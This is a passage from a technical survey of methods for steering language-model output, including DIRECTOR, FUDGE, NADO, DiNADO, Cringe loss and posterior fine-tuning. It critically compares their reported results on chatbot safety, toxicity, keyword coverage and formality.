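Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *CLICK*, measured this loss of variety independently. They sampled 25 replies to each message in conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. A 365-million-parameter BlenderBot fine-tuned only on safe conversations produced at least one toxic reply in the 25 for 45.0 percent of messages. DIRECTOR reduced that to 16.4 percent, but the number of different two-word sequences in the replies, relative to their length, fell from 0.40 to 0.26. GeDi had a similar toxicity score, 18.7 percent, and even less variety, at 0.14. Any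 method that removes many possible replies would be expected to lose some variety, but CLICK, which fine-tunes the model to give unsafe replies a lower probability than safe ones, reached 8.4 percent with a variety score of 0.49, so safety didn't require such a large loss.

### Was the comparison with FUDGE fair?

FUDGE's safety score was only two points above that of unsteered BlenderBot, but this is weak evidence about FUDGE because Arora and colleagues let it choose among only the 10 most likely tokens at each step, while Yang and Klein had used 200. After a hostile message, the 10 most likely tokens may all lead towards a hostile reply. DIRECTOR could raise the probability of any token in the vocabulary. DIRECTOR also used a steering strength of 5 in the safety test, whereas Arora and colleagues describe FUDGE's step as a plain multiplication of the two probabilities, which is equivalent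 to a strength of 1. At strength 5, the probability of a token with h = 0.98 rises 53 percent relative to that of a token with h = 0.90, compared with 9 percent at strength 1.

The short list can't be the whole explanation, because FUDGE worked well with 10 candidates in the contradiction test. A longer list would also have made FUDGE much slower, because its classifier here was a transformer with 300 million parameters, nearly as large as the chatbot. Yang and Klein had used small classifiers. DIRECTOR's speed advantage is therefore better established than its safety advantage over a well-tuned FUDGE.

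### Repetition

The third test concerned repetition in GPT-2 Medium's output. GPT-2 generated continuations of news articles and other texts, and a program, rather than human annotators, marked each token that belonged to a repeated sequence. Training on the model's own output avoids the mismatch between training texts and generated texts. But the labels describe the text so far, so a score here is the chance that a token is part of a repetition now, not a preference probability.

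On a combined measure of repeated sequences of one to five tokens, where lower is better, unsteered GPT-2 scored 74.8 and DIRECTOR scored 22.9. Part of the drop came from DIRECTOR's shorter outputs, which averaged about 30 tokens instead of 51. When Arora and colleagues fixed the length at 52 tokens, DIRECTOR scored 36.0, still less than half of GPT-2's original score. Label normalization made no real difference, with a score of 23.3.

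Simpler methods did about as well, so a learned head adds little for a property that a program can check exactly. A rule that forbids repeating any three-token sequence scored 21.0. Unlikelihood training, which fine-tunes the model to lower the probability of unwanted tokens, scored 16.3 when applied to whole generated sequences, but it requires the model to generate text during training.

### How much of the gain comes from reweighting

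Joint training fits the preference head and also changes the base distribution, because the labeled batches alter the transformer that produces p(v|s) and the language-model head keeps learning from ordinary text. Setting γ to 0 therefore gives ordinary decoding from the jointly trained model, not from the model that training started with. The language-model head's perplexity rose slightly in some of the experiments. Arora and colleagues suggest that the shared network can't do both tasks quite as well as it could do one.

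DIRECTOR also includes a version in which the transformer and the language-model head were frozen and only the preference head was trained. This keeps the base distribution fixed, so any improvement comes from reweighting alone.

| Test | Unsteered | Frozen model | Joint training | Share of the gain achieved with the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | 60.7% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 57% |
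| Replies without contradiction | 77.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 95% |
| Repetition score (lower is better) | 74.8 | 34.3 | 22.9 | 78% |

Reweighting alone accounts for nearly all the gain on contradictions but only slightly more than half the gain on safety. Joint training may produce the rest by giving the preference head better information or by making the base distribution itself safer. Arora and colleagues favor the first explanation, on the grounds that the preference head is weaker when the rest of the network can't adapt to it. A single layer can use only the information that is readily available in the frozen hidden state. In preliminary experiments, extra layers made the preference head more accurate but also slower and more memory-intensive.

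Generating from the jointly trained model with γ = 0 would help separate the two explanations, but the reported results don't include that test.

*The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022), from a Meta group that overlapped with DIRECTOR's, tested a variant a few months later that gives indirect evidence for the second explanation. To compute the preference score, the variant multiplies the language model's own logit for each token by one learned number, adds another and applies the sigmoid, so the preference head has no separate table of weights. As long as the multiplier is positive, a token with a higher base probability also gets a higher preference score. Reweighting can then make likely tokens more likely, but it can never move a safe token ahead of an unsafe one that the base distribution ranks higher. Any such change in ranking must come from fine-tuning.

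This two-parameter version produced safe replies 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for the full DIRECTOR in the same test, so most of the safety gain seems achievable without an independent preference head. The gap was wider on contradictions, at 92.5 percent compared with 94.7 percent. In the frozen model, reweighting also mattered more for contradictions than for safety.

Adolphs and colleagues' main method drops the second head. For each token in an unwanted text, the Cringe loss trains the language model to prefer one of its own other likely tokens. One round of this training gave 94.5 percent safe replies and 95.3 percent without contradiction. In a second round, the model learned from its own replies after a classifier had labeled them, and the scores rose to 99.9 and 96.5 percent. The safety test favored this method, because the same classifier labeled the training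 replies and graded the test. When Adolphs and colleagues graded the safety test with Perspective API, an outside toxicity detector, DIRECTOR scored 100.0 percent and the two-round method 99.9.

Fine-tuning can thus match DIRECTOR's safety score, and the resulting model needs no special decoding program. DIRECTOR's one remaining practical advantage is that the user can change the steering strength after training.

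### Learning from users' feedback

Safety data come with clear labels, but a deployed chatbot mostly receives approval or disapproval of single replies. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) studied how to learn from such feedback in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, part of the work on BlenderBot 3, Meta's next chatbot. Crowdworkers talked to two existing chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which have about 3 billion parameters each and can search the internet. The crowdworkers marked whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they identified what had gone wrong and supplied a correction, such as a better search query, a relevant passage from the results or a better reply.

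The researchers then trained the chatbots on different kinds of feedback, and crowdworkers talked to the new versions. The table gives the share of replies that the crowdworkers marked as good.

| Training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good/bad marks, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad marks, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies, fine-tuning | 40.3% | 52.2% |
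| Corrections to each step, fine-tuning | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Good/bad marks and corrections to each step, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

DIRECTOR beat reranking by less than two points when both used the good/bad marks. With only those marks as feedback, DIRECTOR didn't improve the crowdworkers' overall ratings of the conversations, which were 3.07 out of 5 for BlenderBot 2 (3.09 without feedback) and 3.48 for SeeKeR (3.52 without feedback). Corrections were more informative, since they show the model what to write instead. The best results came from training the language-model head on the corrections and the preference head on the good/bad marks. This added 5.0 points for BlenderBot 2 and 2.4 for SeeKeR over fine-tuning on the corrections alone.

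These gains again don't show how much the separate head contributes. Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2 on the same feedback data and measured word overlap with human-written replies. The full DIRECTOR scored 16.8, the two-parameter version 17.5 and the Cringe loss 17.8. Word overlap is a crude measure of reply quality, but these scores are no evidence that an independent head helped.

Corrections are also rarer in practice than in this study, because few users bother to write them. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) kept only a fifth of the good/bad marks and corrections. They trained one model to predict the missing marks and another to rewrite bad replies based on users' complaints. After BlenderBot 2 was fine-tuned on the results, 41.9 percent of its replies were good. Adding DIRECTOR, which could also learn from the bad replies,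 raised this to 45.5 percent. But on topics absent from the training data, word overlap with human-written replies fell from 18.5 to 17.7.

Meta released BlenderBot 3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *BlenderBot 3* that the chatbot had learned from the corrections to each step "but not yet DIRECTOR", which they expected to use in the next release. For safety, the chatbot relied partly on a separate classifier that checked each finished reply. If the reply was classified as unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

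The next release, BlenderBot 3x (2023), used the Cringe loss instead. Adolphs and colleagues had criticized DIRECTOR for requiring a changed architecture, which makes it harder to add to existing models and software. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how BlenderBot 3x was trained on conversations with members of the public. Evaluators rated 94.4 percent of its replies as good, up from 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3.

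## NADO (2022): learning the preference probability from the model's own samples

FUDGE and DIRECTOR learn from labeled texts, which often come from somewhere other than the model being steered. Meng and colleagues built NADO, short for "neurally-decomposed oracle", to learn from texts that the base model writes itself. A program marks each finished text yes or no, and a small network learns to predict the mark from the beginning of the text.

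### Training on the model's own texts

Meng and colleagues call the marking program the oracle, and it can be any program that answers yes or no about a finished text. They used a keyword checker in one experiment and a formality classifier in the other. The base model stays frozen.

The network trains on labeled prefixes, as FUDGE's classifier does. Write R(s) for its estimate at prefix s. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the same as for DIRECTOR's preference head: −log R(s) for a yes-text and −log(1 − R(s)) for a no-text. Among the base model's texts that start with s, a fraction V(s) are yes-texts, so the average loss is

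−V(s) log R(s) − (1 − V(s)) log(1 − R(s))

The derivative with respect to R is (R − V) / (R(1 − R)), which is zero only at R = V. With enough samples and a flexible enough network, training therefore brings R to the true prefix value V without summing over all possible continuations.

This argument requires texts drawn from the base distribution itself. For the keyword experiments, Meng and colleagues instead used top-p sampling at 0.8, which leaves out the least likely tokens at each step, up to about a fifth of the total probability. Their network therefore estimates how often a slightly truncated version of the base model would succeed.

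Like DIRECTOR's preference head, the network computes its estimates R(sv) of h(v|s) for the whole vocabulary in one pass. The program multiplies each estimate by the base model's probability for that token, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The network is small, with four transformer layers for GPT-2 Large and a three-layer decoder for the translation model. Meng and colleagues estimate that steering at most doubles the time per token.

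### The closest distribution that always passes

NADO's target is the distribution closest to the base model p among all distributions q that never produce a rejected text. Meng and colleagues measure closeness by KL(p‖q), the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) over all texts y. This can't be right as printed, because any rejected text that the base model could write has p(y) > 0 and q(y) = 0, which makes its term infinite. Every permitted q is then infinitely far from p, so none is closest.

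The first author's later work, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, uses KL(q‖p) instead, the sum of q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)). A text with q(y) = 0 now adds nothing. The solution takes one line. Let q* be the base distribution restricted to accepted texts, so that q*(y) = p(y)/V₀ for each of them, where V₀ is the share of the base model's texts that pass. For any q that produces only accepted texts,

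KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (V₀ q*(y)) ) = KL(q‖q*) + log(1/V₀)

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero only when q = q*. So q* is the closest distribution, and the product rule generates it one token at a time, by the cancellation argument. The smallest possible KL divergence from the base model is log(1/V₀), which in natural logarithms is 0.94 when 39 percent of texts pass and 6.9 when one in a thousand does.

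The choice of direction matters only when the oracle must accept every text. If the user asks for a share r of accepted texts that is below 1, both divergences are finite and have the same minimum. The weights for this soft constraint, given earlier as two factors, simplify to

q(v|s) ∝ p(v|s) × [(r − V₀) h(v|s) + (1 − r) V₀]

With r = 0.8 and V₀ = 0.39, the bracket is 0.41 h + 0.078, so even a token with h = 0 keeps some probability. The 2022 version fixes the share of passing outputs at exactly r, which would lower a model that already passes 95 percent of the time to 80 percent. In 2024, Meng and colleagues instead required a share of at least r, which leaves such a model unchanged.

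### How estimation errors add up

Meng and colleagues also ask how far the steered texts can drift from q* if the estimates are slightly wrong. They assume that every R(s) is within a factor δ of the true V(s), meaning between V(s)/δ and δV(s). For texts of L tokens, they prove that

KL(q*‖q) < (2L + 2) ln δ

The bound drops to 2 ln δ if the estimates are also consistent from step to step, meaning that they obey the same recursion as the true values:

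R(s) = Σ p(v|s) × R(sv)

The two bounds follow from writing each step's probability as p(v|s) × R(sv)/R(s), divided by a normaliser that makes the step's probabilities sum to one. Over a whole text, the ratios cancel except for the first and last estimates, each of which can be off by a factor of δ. Each of the L normalisers can also be off by a factor of δ², but if the estimates are consistent, every normaliser is exactly 1.

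For δ = 1.1 and L = 100, the bounds are about 19.3 and 0.19. The first guarantees little. With V₀ = 0.39, the unsteered model is only 0.94 away from the target, so a bound of 19.3 doesn't rule out that steering moved the model further away.

The first bound is much looser than necessary. The divergence at a single step is the logarithm of the average error factor minus the average of the factor's logarithm, with both averages taken under the exact posterior. By Hoeffding's lemma, this difference is at most (ln δ)²/2. Over 100 tokens with δ = 1.1, the total is at most about 0.45.

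But the limit still grows with length, and so can the actual error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally common in passing texts. Suppose the estimate is 10 percent too high whenever the latest letter is a. The program then picks the letter a 52.4 percent of the time. The divergence is only 0.11 after 100 letters, but it reaches 1.1 after 1,000 and keeps growing. If the estimates were consistent and equally accurate, the divergence could never exceed 0.19. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that estimates fitted by regression have no reason to be consistent.

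NADO's training loss therefore includes a penalty for inconsistency. At each position, the program averages the network's estimates for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence between this average and the network's estimate for the current prefix, with each treated as the probability of a yes, so it is zero only if the two agree.

The penalty probably also helps by training the outputs for unlabeled tokens. NADO's samples, like DIRECTOR's, label only one token at each position, but the penalty involves all the outputs, weighted by their base probabilities. It requires only that the weighted average be right, whereas DIRECTOR's label normalization pulls unlabeled outputs towards a fixed value. When Meng and colleagues left the penalty out of a keyword experiment, the text still contained the keywords, but its quality held up less well as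 training went on.

Other methods correct for inconsistency during generation. Zhao and colleagues have the program write several drafts in parallel and, after each token, copy some and drop others according to a weight. If the product rule chooses the tokens, a draft's weight before the final step is Σ p(v|s)R(sv) / R(s), which equals 1 when the estimates are consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues let the program occasionally delete the latest token, with a probability that depends on the estimates. If an exact checker judges the finished texts, errors in the intermediate estimates no longer bias the result, but the number of steps grows at least with the square of the text's length.

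Both of NADO's bounds also assume that the estimate is within a factor of δ of the true value, which a network that outputs probabilities can't quite achieve. Where the true value is zero, the estimate must be zero too, but the network normally gives at least a small positive number. Rejected texts therefore become rare but remain possible.

### Sentences from keywords

In the first experiment, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write sentences containing given keywords. They used seven keywords for Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and four for news, and the keywords had to appear in the given order and form. CommonGen, a test of everyday knowledge, allows any order and any inflection, such as "looked" for "look". NADO learned from 32 sampled texts for each set of keywords.

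One base model was fine-tuned to write from keywords. The other was fine-tuned only on the same kind of text and never received the keywords, so only the NADO network could provide information about them. Coverage is the share of keyword constraints that the output meets.

| Base model and steering | Coverage, Yelp | Coverage, news | Coverage, CommonGen | BLEU, CommonGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives keywords, unsteered | 91.2% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 23.5 |
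| Receives keywords, NADO | 96.7% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 30.8 |
| No keywords, unsteered | 5.4% | 0.9% | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| No keywords, warm-up only | 75.4% | 66.7% | 79.7% | 20.9 |
| No keywords, warm-up and NADO | 95.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 26.2 |

For the keywords "kid", "room" and "dance", the unsteered model wrote about a boy and a girl and left out "kid". With NADO it wrote "A kid is dancing in the room." Human raters scored the CommonGen sentences from 1 to 3. NADO raised the overall average from 2.37 to 2.47, a small but statistically significant gain. Human-written sentences averaged 2.56.

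NADO also did well against methods designed for keywords. A*esque decoding, which searches ahead for continuations that contain the keywords, had 97.6 percent coverage and a BLEU score of 28.2 on CommonGen, though it was tested on a different part of the data. InsNet, which starts from the keywords and fills in the words between them, covered every keyword but had a BLEU score of only 18.7. On the reviews and news, where the keyword order was fixed, InsNet's BLEU scores were about as good as NADO's.

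A learned estimate can't guarantee that every required keyword appears, but some newer methods can. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns the constraint into a finite automaton, a small machine that tracks which requirements the text has met so far. The method blocks any token that would make it impossible to meet the constraint within the remaining length. A second version also estimates how likely each valid ending is. The method works only for constraints that a finite automaton can express, which excludes politeness and formality.

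### When acceptable samples are rare

The model without keywords shows the main weakness of learning from samples. If almost no sampled text passes, almost every label is a no, and the network can reach a very low loss by always predicting a value near zero, which gives no useful guidance.

Meng and colleagues handle this with importance sampling. They use a partly trained network to steer the base model, so that more of the sampled texts pass, and then multiply each text's loss by p(y)/q̂(y), where p is the base model's distribution and q̂ is the steered one. Suppose an acceptable text has a probability of one in a million under p and one in a thousand under q̂. Steering makes it appear a thousand times as often, but its loss is multiplied by one thousandth each time. The expected loss is unchanged, so the network still learns the base model's success rate.

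This requires a network that is already somewhat useful, so Meng and colleagues start with a warm-up. They train the network, leaving the base model unchanged, to make the steered distribution assign high probability to acceptable example texts. They always used the warm-up for the model without keywords because training didn't work well otherwise. NADO normally doesn't need outside examples, but it does in this case.

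When the base model already received the keywords, the warm-up lowered NADO's coverage from 97.1 to 95.9 percent on CommonGen and from 91.9 to 86.1 percent on news.

A milder problem is that the samples can be nearly all the same, as they often are in translation. Meng and colleagues address this by sampling at a higher temperature and reweighting the loss in a similar way.

### The objection to FUDGE

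Meng and colleagues argue that FUDGE multiplies mismatched probabilities. The base model's probabilities come from one body of text and the classifier's from another, so their product isn't the posterior of either. NADO avoids this by learning from the base model's own output.

The objection is sound in principle, but it applies only to FUDGE's formality experiment. In the topic and couplet experiments, Yang and Klein trained their classifiers on texts from the model they were steering. The NADO paper also describes FUDGE as relying on token-level labels, but both methods use labels for whole texts.

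Meng and colleagues make the comparison in the formality experiment, which tests a case with a mismatch. The base model, MarianMT, translated 10,000 informal Spanish sentences eight times each. FUDGE's formality classifier then labeled the finished translations, and NADO learned from the labels.

| Method | BLEU | Average formality |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, unsteered | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
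| NADO | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, samples at temperature 1.25 | 21.04 | 0.53 |

NADO's advantage is about three BLEU points and two or three points of formality. Meng and colleagues conjecture that the matching data explain it, and they may be right, but the two systems also differ in other ways. FUDGE's classifier is a small recurrent network that takes only the English text as input. NADO's network is a transformer that shares MarianMT's encoder, so it also has access to the Spanish sentence, which should help it predict the rest of the translation. Training FUDGE's classifier on MarianMT's translations would have isolated the effect of the data.

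The gains may also be partly superficial. BLEU here measures overlap with fluent, formal rewrites of the translations, so correcting capitalization and dropping hesitations can raise it. In one example, NADO's only change was to capitalize the first word. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may respond to words such as "uh" and "gonna", in which case NADO would learn to avoid those words rather than to write formally.

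### What DiNADO changed

In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of NADO's training problems. Sidi Lu was joint first author of the original NADO paper.

One cause is the warm-up, which trains only the steered distribution. A factor common to all candidates cancels out of that distribution, so the warm-up can't distinguish estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 from estimates of 0.08 and 0.04. The main training stage needs actual probabilities, so it then has to correct the scale. This may be why the warm-up did harm when the base model was already good.

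Lu and colleagues also show that the training signal is noisy when acceptable texts are rare. If the estimated probability that a text will be acceptable is 0.01 and the text turns out to be acceptable, the derivative of the loss with respect to the estimate is −100, so a few such samples can dominate a batch. The −100 figure overstates the problem for a network with a sigmoid output, because the derivative with respect to the score fed into the sigmoid never exceeds 1 in size. Such a network still has very few acceptable texts to learn from.

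DiNADO separates the scale from the comparison between tokens:

R(sv) = β(s) × r(v|s)

Here r is normalised over the vocabulary, for example to sum to 1, and β(s) is a single number for each prefix. Only r affects the choice of token, so the warm-up can train r without training β.

The "Hard" version calculates β from the previous step so that the estimates are always exactly consistent. By NADO's second error bound, this should be the best choice, but it did worse than the "Soft" version, which learns β at every step and keeps the penalty. With a small GPT-2 as the steering network, Hard scored 28.9 BLEU on CommonGen and Soft scored 31.6. Exact consistency carries an error in the first estimate through the whole text, so the tight bound helps only if consistency doesn't reduce accuracy too much. In the politeness example, the true V₀ is 0.39 and the word "fair" raises the chance of a yes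 to 0.8, a factor of about 2.05. If the network had estimated V₀ as 0.6, exact consistency would give an estimate of 1.23 after "fair", which is not a probability.

Lu and colleagues also remove duplicate samples and weight each remaining text by its probability under the base model, rather than by how often it was sampled. The table shows BLEU and coverage on CommonGen for different numbers of samples per keyword set.

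| Samples | NADO | DiNADO-Soft | DiNADO-Soft with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.1, 87.4% | 26.6, 92.7% | 28.6, 96.7% |
| 32 | 30.8, 97.6% | 30.9, 97.1% | 31.3, 97.9% |
| 64 | 30.8, 97.8% | 30.9, 97.0% | 31.6, 98.6% |

Separating the scale helped when there were few samples per input but made almost no difference with 32 or more. Reweighting accounts for most of the remaining gain. With 32 samples per input, the original NADO was nearly as good as the modified version.

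The larger improvement came from "DiNADO-Merge", which has no separate steering network. Lu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the base model and treat its next-token distribution as q. Dividing q by p gives r, up to a scale, and a small classifier supplies β. They can then train the copy with NADO's loss, and the trained copy generates text by itself at the speed of the base model. It reached a BLEU score of 32.3 and coverage of 98.4 percent. Picking the best of several outputs raised these to 34.3 and 98.5 percent. On formal translation, its average formality was 0.60, compared with 0.53 for NADO. Lu and colleagues think much of the difference arises because a steering network with a few layers has less capacity than a full copy of the model.

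## Attribute-controlled fine-tuning (2024): training the model towards the posterior

DiNADO-Merge puts the steering into a fine-tuned copy of the base model, so nothing extra has to run during generation. In 2024, Meng and colleagues at UCLA and Amazon also avoided extra computation during generation, but with a different method. They use NADO's small network only during training, to calculate the posterior q(v|s), and fine-tune the language model to approximate q on its own. Their experiments all concern toxicity.

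### A penalty for distance from the posterior

The loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ × KL(p‖q)

L_LM is the next-token loss on a set of training texts, p is the current model's next-token distribution, and q is the posterior that the product rule gives for that model. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues set λ to 5 or 10, depending on the experiment.

The program computes the divergence at every position in a training text, over the whole vocabulary. Writing q as p × h / V gives

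KL(p‖q) = log V(s) − Σ p(v|s) log h(v|s)

The penalty is 0.52 in the three-token politeness example. It is zero when every candidate has the same h, even a low one, so it applies only where the choice of token affects the label. An h of exactly zero would make the penalty infinite, but a network's estimates normally stay slightly above zero.

DIRECTOR's joint training also changes the base distribution, but only through the shared transformer, whereas here the posterior is an explicit target.

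### Why the target has to move

The preference probability depends on which model writes the rest of the text, so the old h is wrong once training has changed the model. If training succeeds completely in the politeness example, the model picks "silly", "fair" and "excellent" with probabilities 0.15, 0.62 and 0.23, and always finishes politely. The true h is then 1 for all three words, and the posterior equals the model's own distribution. Applying the old h again would give 0.02, 0.69 and 0.29, the same as steering the original model with strength 2. This would make "silly" less likely even though every text that begins with it is now polite.

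Keeping the original model's posterior as a fixed target would avoid this error. But L_LM is teaching the model new material at the same time, and a fixed target would pull it back towards a model that never saw that material. Meng and colleagues therefore repeat a loop:

1. The current model continues the training prompts, and a classifier labels each continuation toxic or acceptable.
2. The small network trains on these labels as in NADO, starting from its previous weights.
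3. The program combines the network's estimates with the current model to get q, and freezes q.
4. The language model trains on the loss above, and the next round begins.

In step 1, the program can also reuse existing texts and weight each one by its probability under the current model. This looks fragile for anything but short texts. If one 32-token text has an average log-probability per token 0.5 higher than another, it gets about nine million times the weight. In the main toxicity experiment, the model generated its own samples.

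Meng and colleagues expect the estimates to improve from round to round, as the model moves closer to texts that pass. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) describe an opposing effect in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. As a model improves, it writes fewer bad texts, so training on its own samples corrects the remaining ones less often. They therefore train a second model to produce the bad outputs that the current model is still most likely to write, and then lower the probability of those outputs. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave fewer bad outputs than standard reinforcement learning for the same average reward. They also update their target as the model changes, and in limited testing a target based on the original model did worse.

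The loop is slow because each step waits for the one before. The parallel version samples, fits the network and updates the language model at the same time, with each job using the others' output from the previous round. Each update therefore uses a network trained on samples from the language model two versions earlier. Meng and colleagues report a threefold speed-up when the three jobs take about equally long. This shortens the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

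### Toxicity results

The main experiment used Llama-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, with a NADO network of the same design but only 8 layers. RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen each supplied 50,000 prompts for training and 5,000 for testing, and the models generated 32 tokens after each prompt. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the RealToxicityPrompts continuations from 0 to 1. The measure for ToxiGen was the percentage of continuations that a classifier released with the dataset labeled toxic.

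| Method | Average API toxicity | Toxic on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, unsteered | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| NADO reweighting during generation | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuning towards the posterior, sequential | 0.259 | 11.0% |
| Fine-tuning towards the posterior, parallel | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The stale estimates in the parallel version did not visibly worsen the results. With 5,000 prompts, each ToxiGen percentage varies by about half a point by chance, so the lead over reweighting is reliable for these particular trained models, but the lead over reinforcement learning is slim.

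None of the models came near the stated target of having every continuation pass. For the API labels, the cutoff for "toxic" was a score of 0.1, so the average would have been at most 0.1 if every continuation had passed. The best average was 0.259. The same two scorers were used to label the training data and evaluate the results, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding whatever those scorers react to.

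### General ability

Fine-tuning only on toxic prompts can damage a model's other abilities. In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues trained on equal parts ToxiGen and Wikipedia text, and also tested general ability with a set of commonsense questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They also tried a variant of the loss, called adaptive, that applies the toxicity penalty only to the ToxiGen texts and penalises distance from the original model on the Wikipedia texts.

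| Method | Llama-7B: toxic | MMLU | Commonsense | Falcon-7B: toxic | MMLU | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Removing toxic training texts | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6 | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8 | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| NADO reweighting | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning, not adaptive | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1 | 24.1 | 71.8 |
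| Fine-tuning, adaptive | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 74.5 |

Without the adaptive penalty, fine-tuning reduced general ability about as much as reweighting did. The advantage on these tests therefore comes from treating the two kinds of text differently, and a decoding program could do something similar by switching off the reweighting for ordinary prompts. Falcon's MMLU scores are weak evidence either way, because guessing would score 25.

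The adaptive model still wrote acceptable prose. OPT-30B, an older and larger language model used as a judge, rated its continuations above the original Llama's in 51.4 percent of comparisons and above the reinforcement-learning model's in 61.3 percent.

A third experiment tested whether a model can learn to recognise toxic comments without learning to write them. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-7B on comments from the Jigsaw dataset, each followed by its label. They measured recognition by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

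| Training | API toxicity of output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.910 |
| Comments and labels | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| Comments and labels, with the toxicity penalty | 0.288 | 0.959 |
| Labels only | 0.314 | 0.972 |

The penalty more than cancelled the rise in toxicity and kept nearly all of the gain in recognition. In the last row, the loss covered only the labels, so the model was not trained to write the comments. It recognised toxicity best of all, and its own toxicity did not rise. This weakens the case for needing the penalty, though the penalty does reduce toxicity below the starting level.

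### Why did fine-tuning beat reweighting?

Meng and colleagues credit the repeated rounds. If h were exact, one round would be enough, so repetition can only help because the estimate of h is imperfect. The estimate is probably worst on prefixes that the steered model writes often but the unsteered model rarely does. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) reports the same problem with scoring functions trained only on a base model's samples. It refits the scoring function in rounds, on text with increasingly high reward, and leaves the language model unchanged. The benefit of repeated rounds therefore isn't specific to fine-tuning.

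The results could have other explanations. Fine-tuning adjusts all 32 layers of Llama-7B, while the NADO network has 8 layers, and Lu and colleagues had already suspected that small steering networks lack capacity. The network may also lag behind the model as it changes. Each round would then partly repeat the previous correction, which amounts to a steering strength above 1, whereas the reported reweighting uses a single strength. A fairer comparison would have used reweighting with an adjustable strength, or with a network refitted over five rounds.

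The two approaches tied on toxicity with Falcon, at 7.3 percent, which is the best reason for caution about the claim that fine-tuning controls better. The derivation holds for any yes-or-no label, but that claim rests on one attribute and one of the two models tested. Toxicity is also fairly easy to learn from short texts. The results don't show how well fine-tuning would work for a label that depends on the end of a long answer, and Meng and colleagues leave other attributes to future work.

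### What remains adjustable afterwards

Reweighting runs the 8-layer network for every token, which adds roughly a quarter more computation for Llama-7B, but as with DIRECTOR, the operator can change the strength or switch the control off at any time. With fine-tuning, λ sets the strength in advance, and changing it means training again. The operator can partly recover this flexibility by combining the original and tuned models' distributions as p^(1−β) × p_tuned^β, but this requires running two full models. If the tuned model has reached the posterior, the combination equals p × h^β.

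A control that is easy to switch off is a drawback when the developer publishes the weights and doesn't trust every user. Anyone can skip a reweighting step, but to remove a control that was trained into the model, users need either the weights from before that training or more fine-tuning.

Like reweighting with a learned h, fine-tuning can't rule out rejected texts entirely. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) proves a deeper limit. For example, a base model might write a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a checker might accept only correct solutions. The posterior then contains only solvable puzzles, so a model that writes the puzzle first must determine that a solution exists before writing one. No efficient token-by-token model can match that posterior unless every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve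 (P = NP, which few computer scientists believe). A base model with a preference head is also an efficient token-by-token model, so the limit applies to reweighting too.

They fine-tune the model towards the posterior and then discard any finished text that fails the check. They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by requiring 30-token texts to contain the string "amazing". Before fine-tuning, about one in 435 drafts met the requirement; afterwards, one in 2.4 did. Prompting for the word also raised the success rate, but it made the texts more alike, and "amazing" tended to come near the beginning.

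### Reinforcement learning aims at a similar posterior

The reinforcement-learning baseline looks like a rival method, but its usual form is another approximation to a Bayesian posterior. That form rewards good texts and penalises distance from the base model p. Writing π for the model in training, r(y) for the reward of a text y and τ for the weight of the penalty, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ KL(π‖p)

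Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, define a target in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence:

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting the target into the objective gives

J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from π*.

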